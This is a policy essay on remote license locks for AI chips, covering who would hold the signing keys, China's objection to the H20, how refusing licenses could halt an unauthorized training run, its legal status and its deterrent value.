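China's chip industry will probably still be behind when the first locked chips appear. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before then. Huawei plans instead to stack layers of circuits, but the first Ascend chip made this way isn't due until 2030. Under optimistic assumptions about memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia as early as 2028.

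So a lock that arrived in 2028 could cover most of the world's new computing power for at least a couple of years. One that arrived at the end of 2030 would have little time to spread before China had a substantial alternative, and perhaps chips to sell to other countries that didn't want a lock. Export controls might delay that alternative somewhat, though Epoch AI notes that they don't cover most of the machines used to bond stacked circuits. Besi, a leading Dutch supplier of these machines, made 45 percent of its sales in China by the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year.

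How much time a lock would buy depends on how far behind it kept the people it shut out. Suppose a country had to rely on its own chips and had 1/25 of the leader's computing power, which is roughly Huawei's position against Nvidia in 2026. If it learned of every new algorithm, sixfold annual progress would make up the difference in

ln 25 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.8 years.

It could match the leader's present model in about 22 months, even if it never bought another chip. The same calculation for China's actual share of the world's AI computing power, about a seventh of the American share, gives 13 months. Lohn puts the real gap between Chinese and American models at about half a year, so Chinese developers are closer than their hardware would suggest. One possible reason is that they learn from American models. Lohn notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet have all accused Chinese developers of training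 on their models' outputs. If an agreement stopped the leaders too, there would be no newer American models to copy, and the delay might be longer.

A year or two could be valuable in a crisis, but a lock can provide that time only if it is already in the chips. This strengthens the case for Petrie's firmware lock despite its weaker security. By his estimate, manufacturers could have it on new chips by the end of 2027, when there would be about 2.5 times as much unlocked computing power as today. A stronger lock that arrived at the end of 2030 would leave 16 times as much computing power unlocked as the firmware lock would. An attacker might break the firmware lock on many of the chips made between those dates, but without it those chips would have no lock at all.

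## Who would hold the keys, and would chip buyers accept them?

Whoever signs the licenses could stop every locked chip, including those of owners who have broken no rule. A chipmaker or a single government would be the easiest signer to set up, but other countries would have little reason to trust it. Several proposals would split the signing power among governments, though nobody has built such a system. China's reaction in 2025 to a suspected off-switch suggests that chips with a lock controlled by the US government would sell badly there.

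### Four possible authorizers

A chipmaker could start issuing licenses soonest. Nvidia, for example, already signs the firmware for its chips and runs servers that could deliver licenses. But it would be policing its own customers, and the US government could order it to refuse licenses to some of them. Google would have a worse conflict of interest, because it would be licensing the TPUs it designs and uses to train its own models.

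A government agency would have less commercial interest and could act quickly, but foreign buyers would be exposed to every change in its policy. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. The April decision affected only new shipments. If the chips had also needed a new license from US officials each week, those officials could have stopped the H20s already running in China in about a week.

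*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions three ways a group of governments could share the power to license chips: any one government may sign a license, a majority must sign, or all must sign. If one signature is enough, a chip stops only when all the governments refuse. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest this rule as a protection against abuse. The rule would work against smugglers and private groups, but any government in the group could keep licensing its own data centers during a forbidden training run. If every signature is necessary, any one government can stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign.

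A treaty body would hold the keys under rules its members had agreed on. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a nuclear facility from a distance. An AI agency that signed chip licenses would therefore be much more powerful than the IAEA, and its members would still have to decide how many of them must agree before it refuses a license.

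### How a quorum works

Under a quorum rule, a license is valid only if at least k of n key holders sign it. If six governments held one key each and any four had to sign, the chip could store all six public keys and check for four valid signatures. Alternatively, each government could compute part of a signature, and any four parts would combine into one signature that the chip checks with a single public key. The second method would suit Petrie's security blocks, which have little room for extra circuits.

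Stopping a chip then takes three refusals, because only three governments are left to sign. In general, it takes

n − k + 1

refusals. Aarne and Petrie print n − k, which would be two in this example, but four governments could still sign after two had refused.

If one of the six governments is training a forbidden model, it will sign its own licenses and need three more signatures. If two allies sign as well, it needs only one more, so the licenses are blocked only if all three remaining governments refuse to sign.

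Some invented probabilities show the trade-off between abuse and deadlock. Suppose that over some period a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing any given key, and each government has a 10 percent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign. If these events are independent, the risks are as follows.

| Signatures required, out of six | Chance that a thief can forge licenses | Chance that lawful chips stop |
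|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 11% | 0.006% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 11% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 47% |

Governments aren't independent of one another, so three close allies could shut down everyone's chips under the four-of-six rule. If the six split into two blocs of three, neither bloc could license anything without the other. Aarne and Petrie allow for states to have different numbers of votes, or for a group of small states to act as one signatory. They expect major powers to insist on enough votes to block a decision alone, because the others might otherwise agree on rules that slowed a chip or a model used mainly in one country.

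Their preferred arrangement applies joint signing to the rules that chips enforce, such as a limit on training computation. Every major power would have to sign any change, and each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months so that owners had to install the next one. If the powers couldn't agree on a new version, a majority could extend the old one to keep every chip from locking.

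The problem remains when there are few signatories. With three, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Requiring only one signature to extend the rules would let a government publicly agree to stricter ones while secretly extending the old ones for a hidden data center. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each government's key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and blocks approval of two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to future research.

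Ansari notes that designers also haven't settled how to choose the signatories, how to manage their keys, or what a chip should do when a signatory doesn't reply.

### What happens if someone steals or destroys the keys

A thief with enough keys could sign unlimited licenses for anyone they chose to help. If the keys were destroyed instead, every chip would use up its remaining licenses and then stop. Chips with Petrie's hardwired public keys could never work again. If this happened to ten million chips that cost $30,000 each, $300 billion worth of hardware would be useless. With the firmware design, the manufacturer could get the chips working again by updating the public key, if its own signing key had survived.

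Some attackers would rather destroy the keys than steal them. A state that trained its models on unlocked domestic chips would lose little if everyone else's chips stopped working. Under the four-of-six rule, it would have to destroy three keys to stop them, whereas a thief would need to steal four. Requiring more of the six signatures would make the keys harder to steal in sufficient number, but an attacker could then stop the chips by destroying fewer of them.

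Petrie proposes encrypted backups in different parts of the world, strict control over who can enter the storage sites, and certified hardware security modules, which sign messages without releasing the key. Backups help most against destruction. If each of the six governments keeps three copies of its key, an attacker has to destroy nine copies to eliminate three keys. A thief still needs only one key copy from each of four governments, and now has 18 places to look. Giving each batch of chips separate keys would also limit the damage from a single disaster.

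Petrie's embedded design needs about 2,300 licenses a second for 100,000 chips, so ten million chips would need about 230,000 a second. At that rate, the authorizer couldn't keep its keys in a vault and would have to connect them to servers that sign automatically. Hackers who took over those servers might not be able to copy the keys, but they could have licenses signed for their own chips or stop the signing. The firmware design needs only one license per chip per week, or about 17 a second for ten million chips, so the authorizer could sign in batches on a computer with no network connection.

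A signatory could also disable its rivals' chips without attacking anyone's keys. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign licenses for anyone else, so its rivals' chips stop while its own keep running. This is one of the worst outcomes of a rule that requires every signature. Requiring a quorum instead would help only if the state and its allies were too few to block licenses.

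One remedy is a basic set of actions that the chips would always allow, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues compare to a bill of rights. It might include any computation on a small cluster with slow outside links, and running specific models that the authorities had approved. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a dispute between governments, or after someone had destroyed the keys. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent permissions, and an approved model might turn out to be dangerous years later.

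### China's objection to the H20

China has already objected to a suspected lock on an Nvidia chip, the H20. The July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales again should have reopened a large market for Nvidia. About two weeks later, on July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company and demanded an explanation of the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

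In the statement TRT World quoted, the regulator gave two reasons for concern. It said that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it didn't name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. The lawmakers' call was real. Two members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House that May, though it had not advanced. The claim about shutdown technology went well beyond the public evidence, since the off-switches researchers had proposed were only designs.

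Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because Nvidia doesn't publish its chip designs or all of its firmware. A summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had also spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most firmly for government or national security work. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* attributed the chip's cool reception partly to Beijing's wariness of American control over its supply of advanced chips.

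It is hard to tell how much of this was fear of an off-switch. Beijing also wanted customers for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and a security scare helped with that. Both motives seem to have lasted into 2026, since Lohn mentioned both in April when discussing why China had bought none of the chips on offer. A bill that had not advanced was enough to give the Chinese regulator a public case against American chips, though the episode can't show how much a real lock would reduce sales.

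Nvidia has since accepted more tracking outside China. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-center chips would have to prove where those chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. They must use Nvidia's Fleet software, which was originally optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a similar condition for cloud companies that want official partner status. These programs track chips and don't disable them, but they bring Beijing's complaint about tracking closer to the truth than it was in 2025.

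### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In the week after the summons, Nvidia published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. The post was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. In it, Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches and argued that they never should have them.

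Nvidia's main argument is that a switch creates a single point of failure, which hackers and hostile states would try to find. Good security relies on several layers of protection, so that one flaw can't bring down a whole system. In the post, Nvidia lists some of the equipment that contains its processors, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It also describes how companies and governments hurried to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in ordinary processors, and says the law rightly requires companies to remove weaknesses rather than add them.

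Nvidia argues against kill switches by citing the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the government kept a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and many potential users didn't trust a device with government access built in. Nvidia also rejects the comparison between a kill switch and a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can leave it off. It says a chip with a kill switch is like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

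Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since a lock would make its chips harder to sell abroad. Supporters of locks can also reply that a published license lock differs from the backdoors described in the post. A backdoor is secret and may let an intruder read data or take over a machine. With a published license lock, the authorizer sends no commands to the chip and can only decline to sign the next license. Buyers know about the restriction, and outside experts can check what it does, which is why Petrie, Aarne and colleagues want the whole FlexHEG design to be open to inspection.

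The reply is a strong answer to the charge of secrecy. It also weakens the claim that the listed equipment is vulnerable, because the proposals concern data-center AI chips, not the processors inside scanners or cars. But a hospital that sends its scans to a data center for analysis would still be affected if the chips there were locked.

But publishing the design doesn't make the authorizer trustworthy. A buyer could examine every circuit, find no hidden function, and still lose the use of the chip when a foreign government stopped signing its licenses. People objected to the Clipper chip even though the US government had openly announced its access to the keys. Nvidia's argument about a single point of failure applies fully to a lock with one key holder. A quorum, backups and permanent permissions would address much of this concern, but only if they worked as intended.

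Publication also can't exclude every hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie note longstanding suspicions that the NSA weakened two public encryption standards, and they think subtle flaws would be even harder to find in a physical enclosure. They suggest that rival states design the lock together and make each other justify every choice. Inspectors would also have to confirm that factories were making the approved design. If they thoroughly tested one finished device in a thousand, and someone had altered 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

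1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Buyers would receive devices at random, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to receive the altered ones.

If two blocs couldn't agree on one design, each could build its own guarantee processor, the part of a FlexHEG device that enforces the rules. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. This would keep either bloc from secretly bypassing the rules through its own processor. However, either bloc could lock the other's chips just by making its own processor give a different output.

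### Why a state might accept a lock

A country that can't buy advanced chips might accept a remote lock to get them. In November 2026, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) described reports that Dell, Supermicro and other server makers had to suspend shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, where data centers now needed export licenses. An operator there might well rather have a chip that Washington could disable than none. US officials could also approve more sales if they could later refuse the licenses the chips need to run.

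This bargain is less attractive to China, which has its own chipmakers and has already turned down American chips that had no known lock. It would be more likely to accept a lock if its rivals' chips had one too. Aarne and Petrie describe a mutual veto in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing power. They don't expect either side to use it often. Its main purpose would be to let a country that was falling behind bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. This would be a gentler form of the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

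The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, so it would have more to lose from a shutdown. It would probably prefer to offer a narrower promise, such as not developing weapons that could defeat other states' nuclear forces. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could verify such a promise for long, because the dangerous inventions may be ones nobody has foreseen. They expect the lagging country to demand the stronger guarantee early, while it still has the military and economic power to bargain for it.

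They also use a simple model to ask whether two rivals would keep an agreement. Each side values the agreement at 1 and winning an AI race at W. Losing the race, or a catastrophe that harms both sides, is worth 0. If c is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that breaks the agreement first would otherwise win, neither side gains by breaking it as long as

W × (1 − c) × p < 1.

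With W = 1.5 and c = 0.1, the agreement holds if p is below 0.74. If winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, p must be below 0.56.

A lock could make p larger, because a state that discovered cheating would still have its chips restricted by the old rules while a cheater that had already broken the lock raced ahead. Under an agreement that relies on inspections alone, that state could start racing at once. If the lock raised p from 0.6 to 0.8, the left side of the formula would rise from 0.81 to 1.08, and cheating would become worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, provided it detected violations quickly.

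The condition also takes for granted that each side expects the other to cooperate. Take W = 1.5, c = 0.1 and p = 0.7. Breaking the agreement first is worth 0.945. Waiting is worth 1 if the other side keeps its word, but only

1.5 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.405

if the other side moves first. A government would therefore do better to break the agreement if it thought the chance of betrayal was above about 9 percent. With p = 0.6, that figure rises to 41 percent. So a lock that inspectors couldn't check would be a poor basis for trust between rivals, even if it worked.

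A government that won't let foreigners hold its keys could make a temporary commitment instead. FlexHEG devices could let it put its own chips under a rule for a fixed time, during which it couldn't remove the rule and others could verify that it was in force. Two rivals might each accept a six-month limit on training and renew it every three months. If one failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning before the limit expired. Neither could switch off the other's chips, which avoids the sovereignty objection, but each would still have to trust that the other hadn't broken the locks on its own chips.

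## Could switching off chips stop an unauthorized training run without force?

Refusing licenses could stop an unauthorized training run if the chips have working locks and the licensor acts early enough. A company or a smuggling ring would probably have to give up. A state with its own chips and engineers might lose only a few days, and governments that wanted to stop the run would be left with sanctions, sabotage or air strikes.

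### From suspicion to shutdown

In this example, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Every chip has a working lock and two seven-day licenses, one in use and one in reserve.

Somebody has to notice the run before its chips can be switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so this cluster would draw about 32 megawatts. They think satellites can usually find data centers of 10 megawatts or more, mainly because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a fairly small building. A classifier they cite found every data center above that size in its test sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. An owner who hides the site is more likely to avoid detection, and they say that nobody can rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

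A satellite image doesn't show what the chips are computing, so investigators would also need a whistleblower, company records or a visit. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation isn't convincing, the agreement's Executive Council can call an inspection, and the host country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, officials may search vehicles that leave the site. But the council has to agree by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block an inspection of its own data centers.

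The authorizer then has to work out which chips to refuse to authorize. A registry that links each chip's identity number to a buyer and a building would identify them, and inspectors could check it against the chips in the racks. Rented chips are harder to deal with, because the same chip may train a forbidden model one day and serve a bank the next. For these, it is simpler for the cloud company to close the account of the customer training the model.

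An authorizer that signs licenses only for chips whose owner and location it has confirmed can deny them to a hidden cluster without finding it, unless someone lies to obtain them.

Someone must then decide to refuse the license. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation is detected. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify an agreement on detecting and responding to AI emergencies today, and give a "maybe" for after five years of serious effort. But they expect that states could verify ordinary rules for data-center computing after the same five years.

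With some invented dates and a cooperative council, the case might go like this:

| Day of the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 | A foreign government notices the cluster and complains |
| 25 | The host government's explanation is due |
| 26 | The council calls an inspection |
| 27 | Inspectors enter and record the chips' identity numbers |
| 30 | The authorizer decides to refuse licenses |
| 37 to 44 | The chips run out of licensed work and halt |

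If the chips' renewal dates were spread evenly over the week, the cluster would do another 10.5 days' worth of work after the refusal and stop with about 45 percent of the planned computation done.

Someone still has to confirm that the training run has stopped. An end to license requests proves little, because a chip with a broken lock doesn't need licenses. Power use is better evidence, because the chips alone draw about 22 megawatts and a utility would notice if that much demand disappeared. If demand stays high after day 44, the owner has probably broken the locks or brought in other chips. A drop in demand isn't conclusive, since the owner might have moved the chips to another building.

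### How long should a license last?

If each license lasts L days and a chip keeps r of them in reserve, the chip can run for up to

(r + 1) × L

days after a refusal. With seven-day licenses and one in reserve, that is 14 days, or about a sixth of a 90-day run. With 90-day licenses, a chip that gets a fresh one on the first day can finish the run without ever asking for another.

Lawful owners want the opposite, because if the network fails or the authorizer's servers go down, a chip that has nearly used up its current license can keep running only on its reserve, which lasts r × L days.

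| License length | Licenses in reserve | Outage that every lawful chip survives | Longest run after refusal | To stop a 90-day run, refuse before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1 day | 2 days | Day 88 |
| 1 day | 7 | 7 days | 8 days | Day 82 |
| 7 days | 1 | 7 days | 14 days | Day 76 |
| 30 days | 1 | 30 days | 60 days | Day 30 |
| 90 days | 1 | 90 days | 180 days | The run starts |

Holding seven one-day licenses in reserve protects lawful owners from outages as well as holding one seven-day license, and it cuts the longest delay before chips stop from 14 days to eight. But it takes seven times as many licenses, which would be a problem for Petrie's 2024 firmware design, where each license may burn one of a chip's few spare fuses. His 2025 design suits this approach better because he already assumed two licenses a day for it. For long outages, Petrie suggests satellite links as a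 backup.

These times also assume the chips run constantly. The licenses in the firmware design count clock cycles, so an owner who expected a refusal could use the remaining cycles only for the most valuable work.

Fourteen days is far too long under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The 32,000 chips would pass that limit in about 22 hours, before any realistic investigation could finish, and would reach 16 times the limit in fourteen days. The draft agreement instead forbids groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so that inspectors are already present when a run begins. A lock could support this rule if unmonitored chips never received licenses.

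Stopping a run also doesn't erase the model. Developers save copies as they go, and the owner could carry the latest one to unlocked chips and continue. Two weeks' notice would even give the owner time to end the run properly, by making the last corrections progressively smaller. In the example, the owner would have a model trained with a little under half of the intended computation. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they make up for the missing half in

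ln 2.2 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 0.44 years,

or a little over five months.

### A company, a smuggling ring and a state

A company under the authorizer's law is the easiest target, but a lock also adds the least there. Regulators can already seek a court order, fine the company or prosecute its managers, and few engineers would risk prison for their employer's training run. A lock would mainly make enforcement faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares advance controls such as chip licensing to payroll taxes, which employers withhold from wages so that the government doesn't have to collect them afterwards. Without licenses, a company couldn't train first and argue in court later, or escape by shipping the chips to a more permissive country. It could still sue, though, and a judge might order the authorizer to keep signing licenses until the case was over.

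The lock would probably make the biggest difference against a group using smuggled chips. Police may not know where the chips are, or the chips may be in a country whose government won't help. A lock would force the smugglers to deceive officials at every renewal, not just until the chips arrive, and each renewal is another chance to catch them. If the group had 10,000 H100s, the chips could do about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the 14 days after a refusal. That is less than 5 percent of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but almost five times the limit in the draft agreement, so even here the lock works only against large runs. The group could instead buy older chips without locks or break the locks, though breaking 10,000 of them one at a time would be expensive.

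Refusing licenses does not affect chips that a state makes itself or bought before locks existed. Suppose a state has 100,000 locked H100s from abroad and domestic chips with the computing power of another 81,000, about the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Together, they could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 16 days. If the authorizer refused all further licenses on the first day, the imported chips could still run for up to 14 days, and the domestic ones could finish the run in another four and a half. Even if the locks worked perfectly, the refusal would delay the model by about two and a half days. The real delay might be longer, because it would be hard to get the two kinds of chip to train one model efficiently. If each license lasted one day and the chips held one in reserve, the run would take about 33 days, more than twice as long as planned.

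That is the best case for the authorizer. A state could also secretly break the locks on its imported chips before it started, and would then learn from the refusal only that others had noticed. Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk in their own plan, conceding that if AI chips continue to exist, there may be too little time to stop a country that openly abandons the agreement. They think such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them.

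### Tractors and chipmaking machines

The best-known case of remote disablement in a war concerns farm machinery. In 2022, Russian troops took equipment from a dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Fylyppov and Lister, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, reported for CNN that the machines traveled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where the thieves couldn't use any of them. CNN's account came from a Ukrainian businessman, but DW's reporting gives it some support. DW reported that Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the equipment, said the machines had a remote lock, and that GPS traced them to Grozny and a nearby village. The lock may not have covered every machine, since Reichenberger (2022), in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted*, counted 27 and described only some as disabled.

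This case is a close parallel to chip smuggling, and it is somewhat encouraging. Someone disabled expensive equipment from another country, during a war, without hurting anyone. But the lock didn't prevent the theft or bring the machines back, and the thieves were trying to crack it, according to an anonymous source in CNN's reporting, quoted by LADbible (2022). The thieves had only a few dozen machines and no obvious preparation, whereas a government planning to use 100,000 locked chips would have engineers ready to try.

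The other case involves the machines that make advanced chips. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Such a switch is meant to make the factories less worth capturing. Nobody is known to have used it, so the report is evidence that governments take remote disablement seriously, but it doesn't show that the method works against a state. ASML also has two advantages over an AI chipmaker. Its machines need frequent servicing and spare parts, so a captured one would soon stop working even if the switch failed, while a data center can run for months without the chipmaker's help. ASML also has to keep track of only a few hundred machines, compared with millions of AI chips.

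### Compared with sanctions, sabotage and strikes

If the locks are already in place, refusing licenses compares well with the alternatives on almost everything except reliability against a state.

| Measure | Speed | Can it be undone? | Harm to others | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing licenses | Days to months, depending on the license | Yes, with a new license | Anyone else who uses the same chips | Low with prior consent, uncertain without it |
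| Sanctions | Usually years | Yes, though trade may not recover | Much of the population | Fairly low |
| Covert sabotage | Hard to predict | Sometimes | Usually small | Moderate if the target finds out |
| Cyberattack on power or cooling | Hours, after long preparation | After repairs | Anyone on the same power grid | High |
| Air strike | Hours to days, after preparation | No | Deaths and damage nearby | Highest |

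Sanctions are too slow to stop a run already under way. The UN Security Council first imposed them on Iran over its nuclear program in 2006, and Iran did not agree until 2015 to the limits that got most of them lifted. A 90-day run could finish dozens of times in that period. The threat of sanctions might still dissuade a government from starting, and sanctions can deprive it of what it needs for the next run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests cutting violators off from chipmaking tools, design software and firmware updates.

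Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best case for sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so a well-made attack can look like bad luck and cause little diplomatic trouble. But such an attack also gives the target no reason to stop trying, and the attacker may not know whether it worked. Air strikes are more certain. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that data centers above ground can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles, and that building them underground would take three to five times as long. It considers strikes probably unnecessary, but recommends that countries build large data centers far from cities in case that is wrong. Neither a strike nor a refused license destroys copies of the model stored elsewhere.

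Refusing a license can harm outsiders too if the cluster also runs services for hospitals or banks. The authorizer can keep licensing the chips that do other work, provided it knows which ones they are.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) provides the strongest argument for another option. It warns that AI projects may become very hard to sabotage or hack. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. A remote lock on chips would give them a milder option to use first, but it would have to withstand tampering by the same well-defended state, which would have the chips in its own laboratories.

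Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risk of war as low if the world builds an "off switch" for AI and then halts, and as high if countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. These ratings are their own judgments, and they favor the first option. Their off switch includes the laws, institutions and monitoring for a coordinated halt as well as a lock on chips, and most of the reduction in risk seems to come from the major powers' agreement to it.

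### Would international law treat it as force?

Probably not, as long as the refusal only stops computers, but no court has ruled on anything like it.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another, and most governments take this to mean armed force. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a nonbinding 2017 study by a group of legal experts, treats a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects match those of a conventional operation that would count as force. Stopping chips by withholding a signature destroys nothing, so it probably wouldn't meet that test. That could change if the chips also controlled a power grid or a hospital's equipment and people died when the chips stopped.

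A separate rule forbids a state from coercing another over matters that each may decide for itself, such as its economic system. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that a US trade embargo and aid cuts did not break this rule. Refusing a license resembles an embargo, since the authorizer withholds something the other state wants. But refusing a license also stops equipment that the other state has already bought, inside its own borders, and its government would surely emphasize this difference.

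Consent would settle much of this. If a state has signed a treaty that says when the authorizer may refuse licenses, a refusal under those terms just applies the treaty. The authorizer's position is weaker if the lock is on an imported chip because another country's export rules required it.

Even if refusing a license broke a legal duty, it might be lawful as a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal step that a state takes to make another state stop its own violation. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. A state should normally demand compliance first. Refusing licenses fits these conditions better than sabotage does. But the target must have violated a legal obligation, and no treaty in force limits the size of training runs.

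Scher and colleagues propose much broader rights. They cite self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the threat may develop too fast for members to wait for an attack. As a last resort, their draft would let members sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware, including in countries that never signed. Members would agree not to treat such actions as aggression, and any member that acted would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed.

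This reading of the law is the draft's own, and it is contentious. Article 51 refers to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Countries outside the agreement would not have consented to its terms, and the Charter takes precedence over other treaties even among members. Refusing licenses would not depend on this reading, because it would fall under the council's milder power to impose extra restrictions on a member that breaks the rules.

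### Would a lock deter anyone?

A lock on AI chips could deter unauthorized training runs as well as stop them. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares chip licensing to the feature that disables lost or stolen iPhones, and there is some evidence that this feature deters theft. Officials said in 2015 that iPhone thefts had fallen by 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York in the year after Apple introduced a stronger lock. Other causes may have contributed, but the lock plausibly helped, because thieves have little reason to steal a phone they expect to be useless.

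A state that expects to break the lock has a different calculation. Suppose it values the finished model at $10 billion and would spend $2 billion on breaking the locks and running the chips. It gains on average by trying if it puts its chance of success above

$2 billion ÷ $10 billion = 20 percent.

The lock therefore deters this state only if the state believes the lock is at least 80 percent likely to hold. Leaders who believe that a rival's lead threatens their country's survival will value the model far more and accept much worse odds of success.

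Deterrence depends on how strong the target believes the lock is, but once a run begins, only the lock's actual strength matters. A state that wrongly believed it could bypass the lock would start a run and have it shut down. A state that overestimated the lock would hold back unnecessarily, at least until it tested a few chips. Because it can test them privately, the target will often know more about the lock's weaknesses than the authorizer does. The authorizer could end up threatening to refuse licenses that the target no longer needs.

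Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang write that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged", and Scher and colleagues likewise call deterrence, including possible military action, central to their agreement. This seems too pessimistic for companies and smugglers. Courts and police can enforce a domestic lock, and a smuggler who can't break the lock can't use the chips, whether or not anyone threatens him. The argument is more convincing for a state that has decided to go ahead, because a lock carries no penalty for trying to break it and may not hold for long.

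A lock could still help in that case by reducing doubt. Governments watching a data center from outside may disagree for weeks about whether it is training a forbidden model. If the authorizer has refused new licenses and thousands of chips are still running after their last licenses expired, the owner has almost certainly broken the locks on purpose. That evidence would make it easier for those governments to agree on sanctions and harder for them to do nothing, which could make an air strike more likely.
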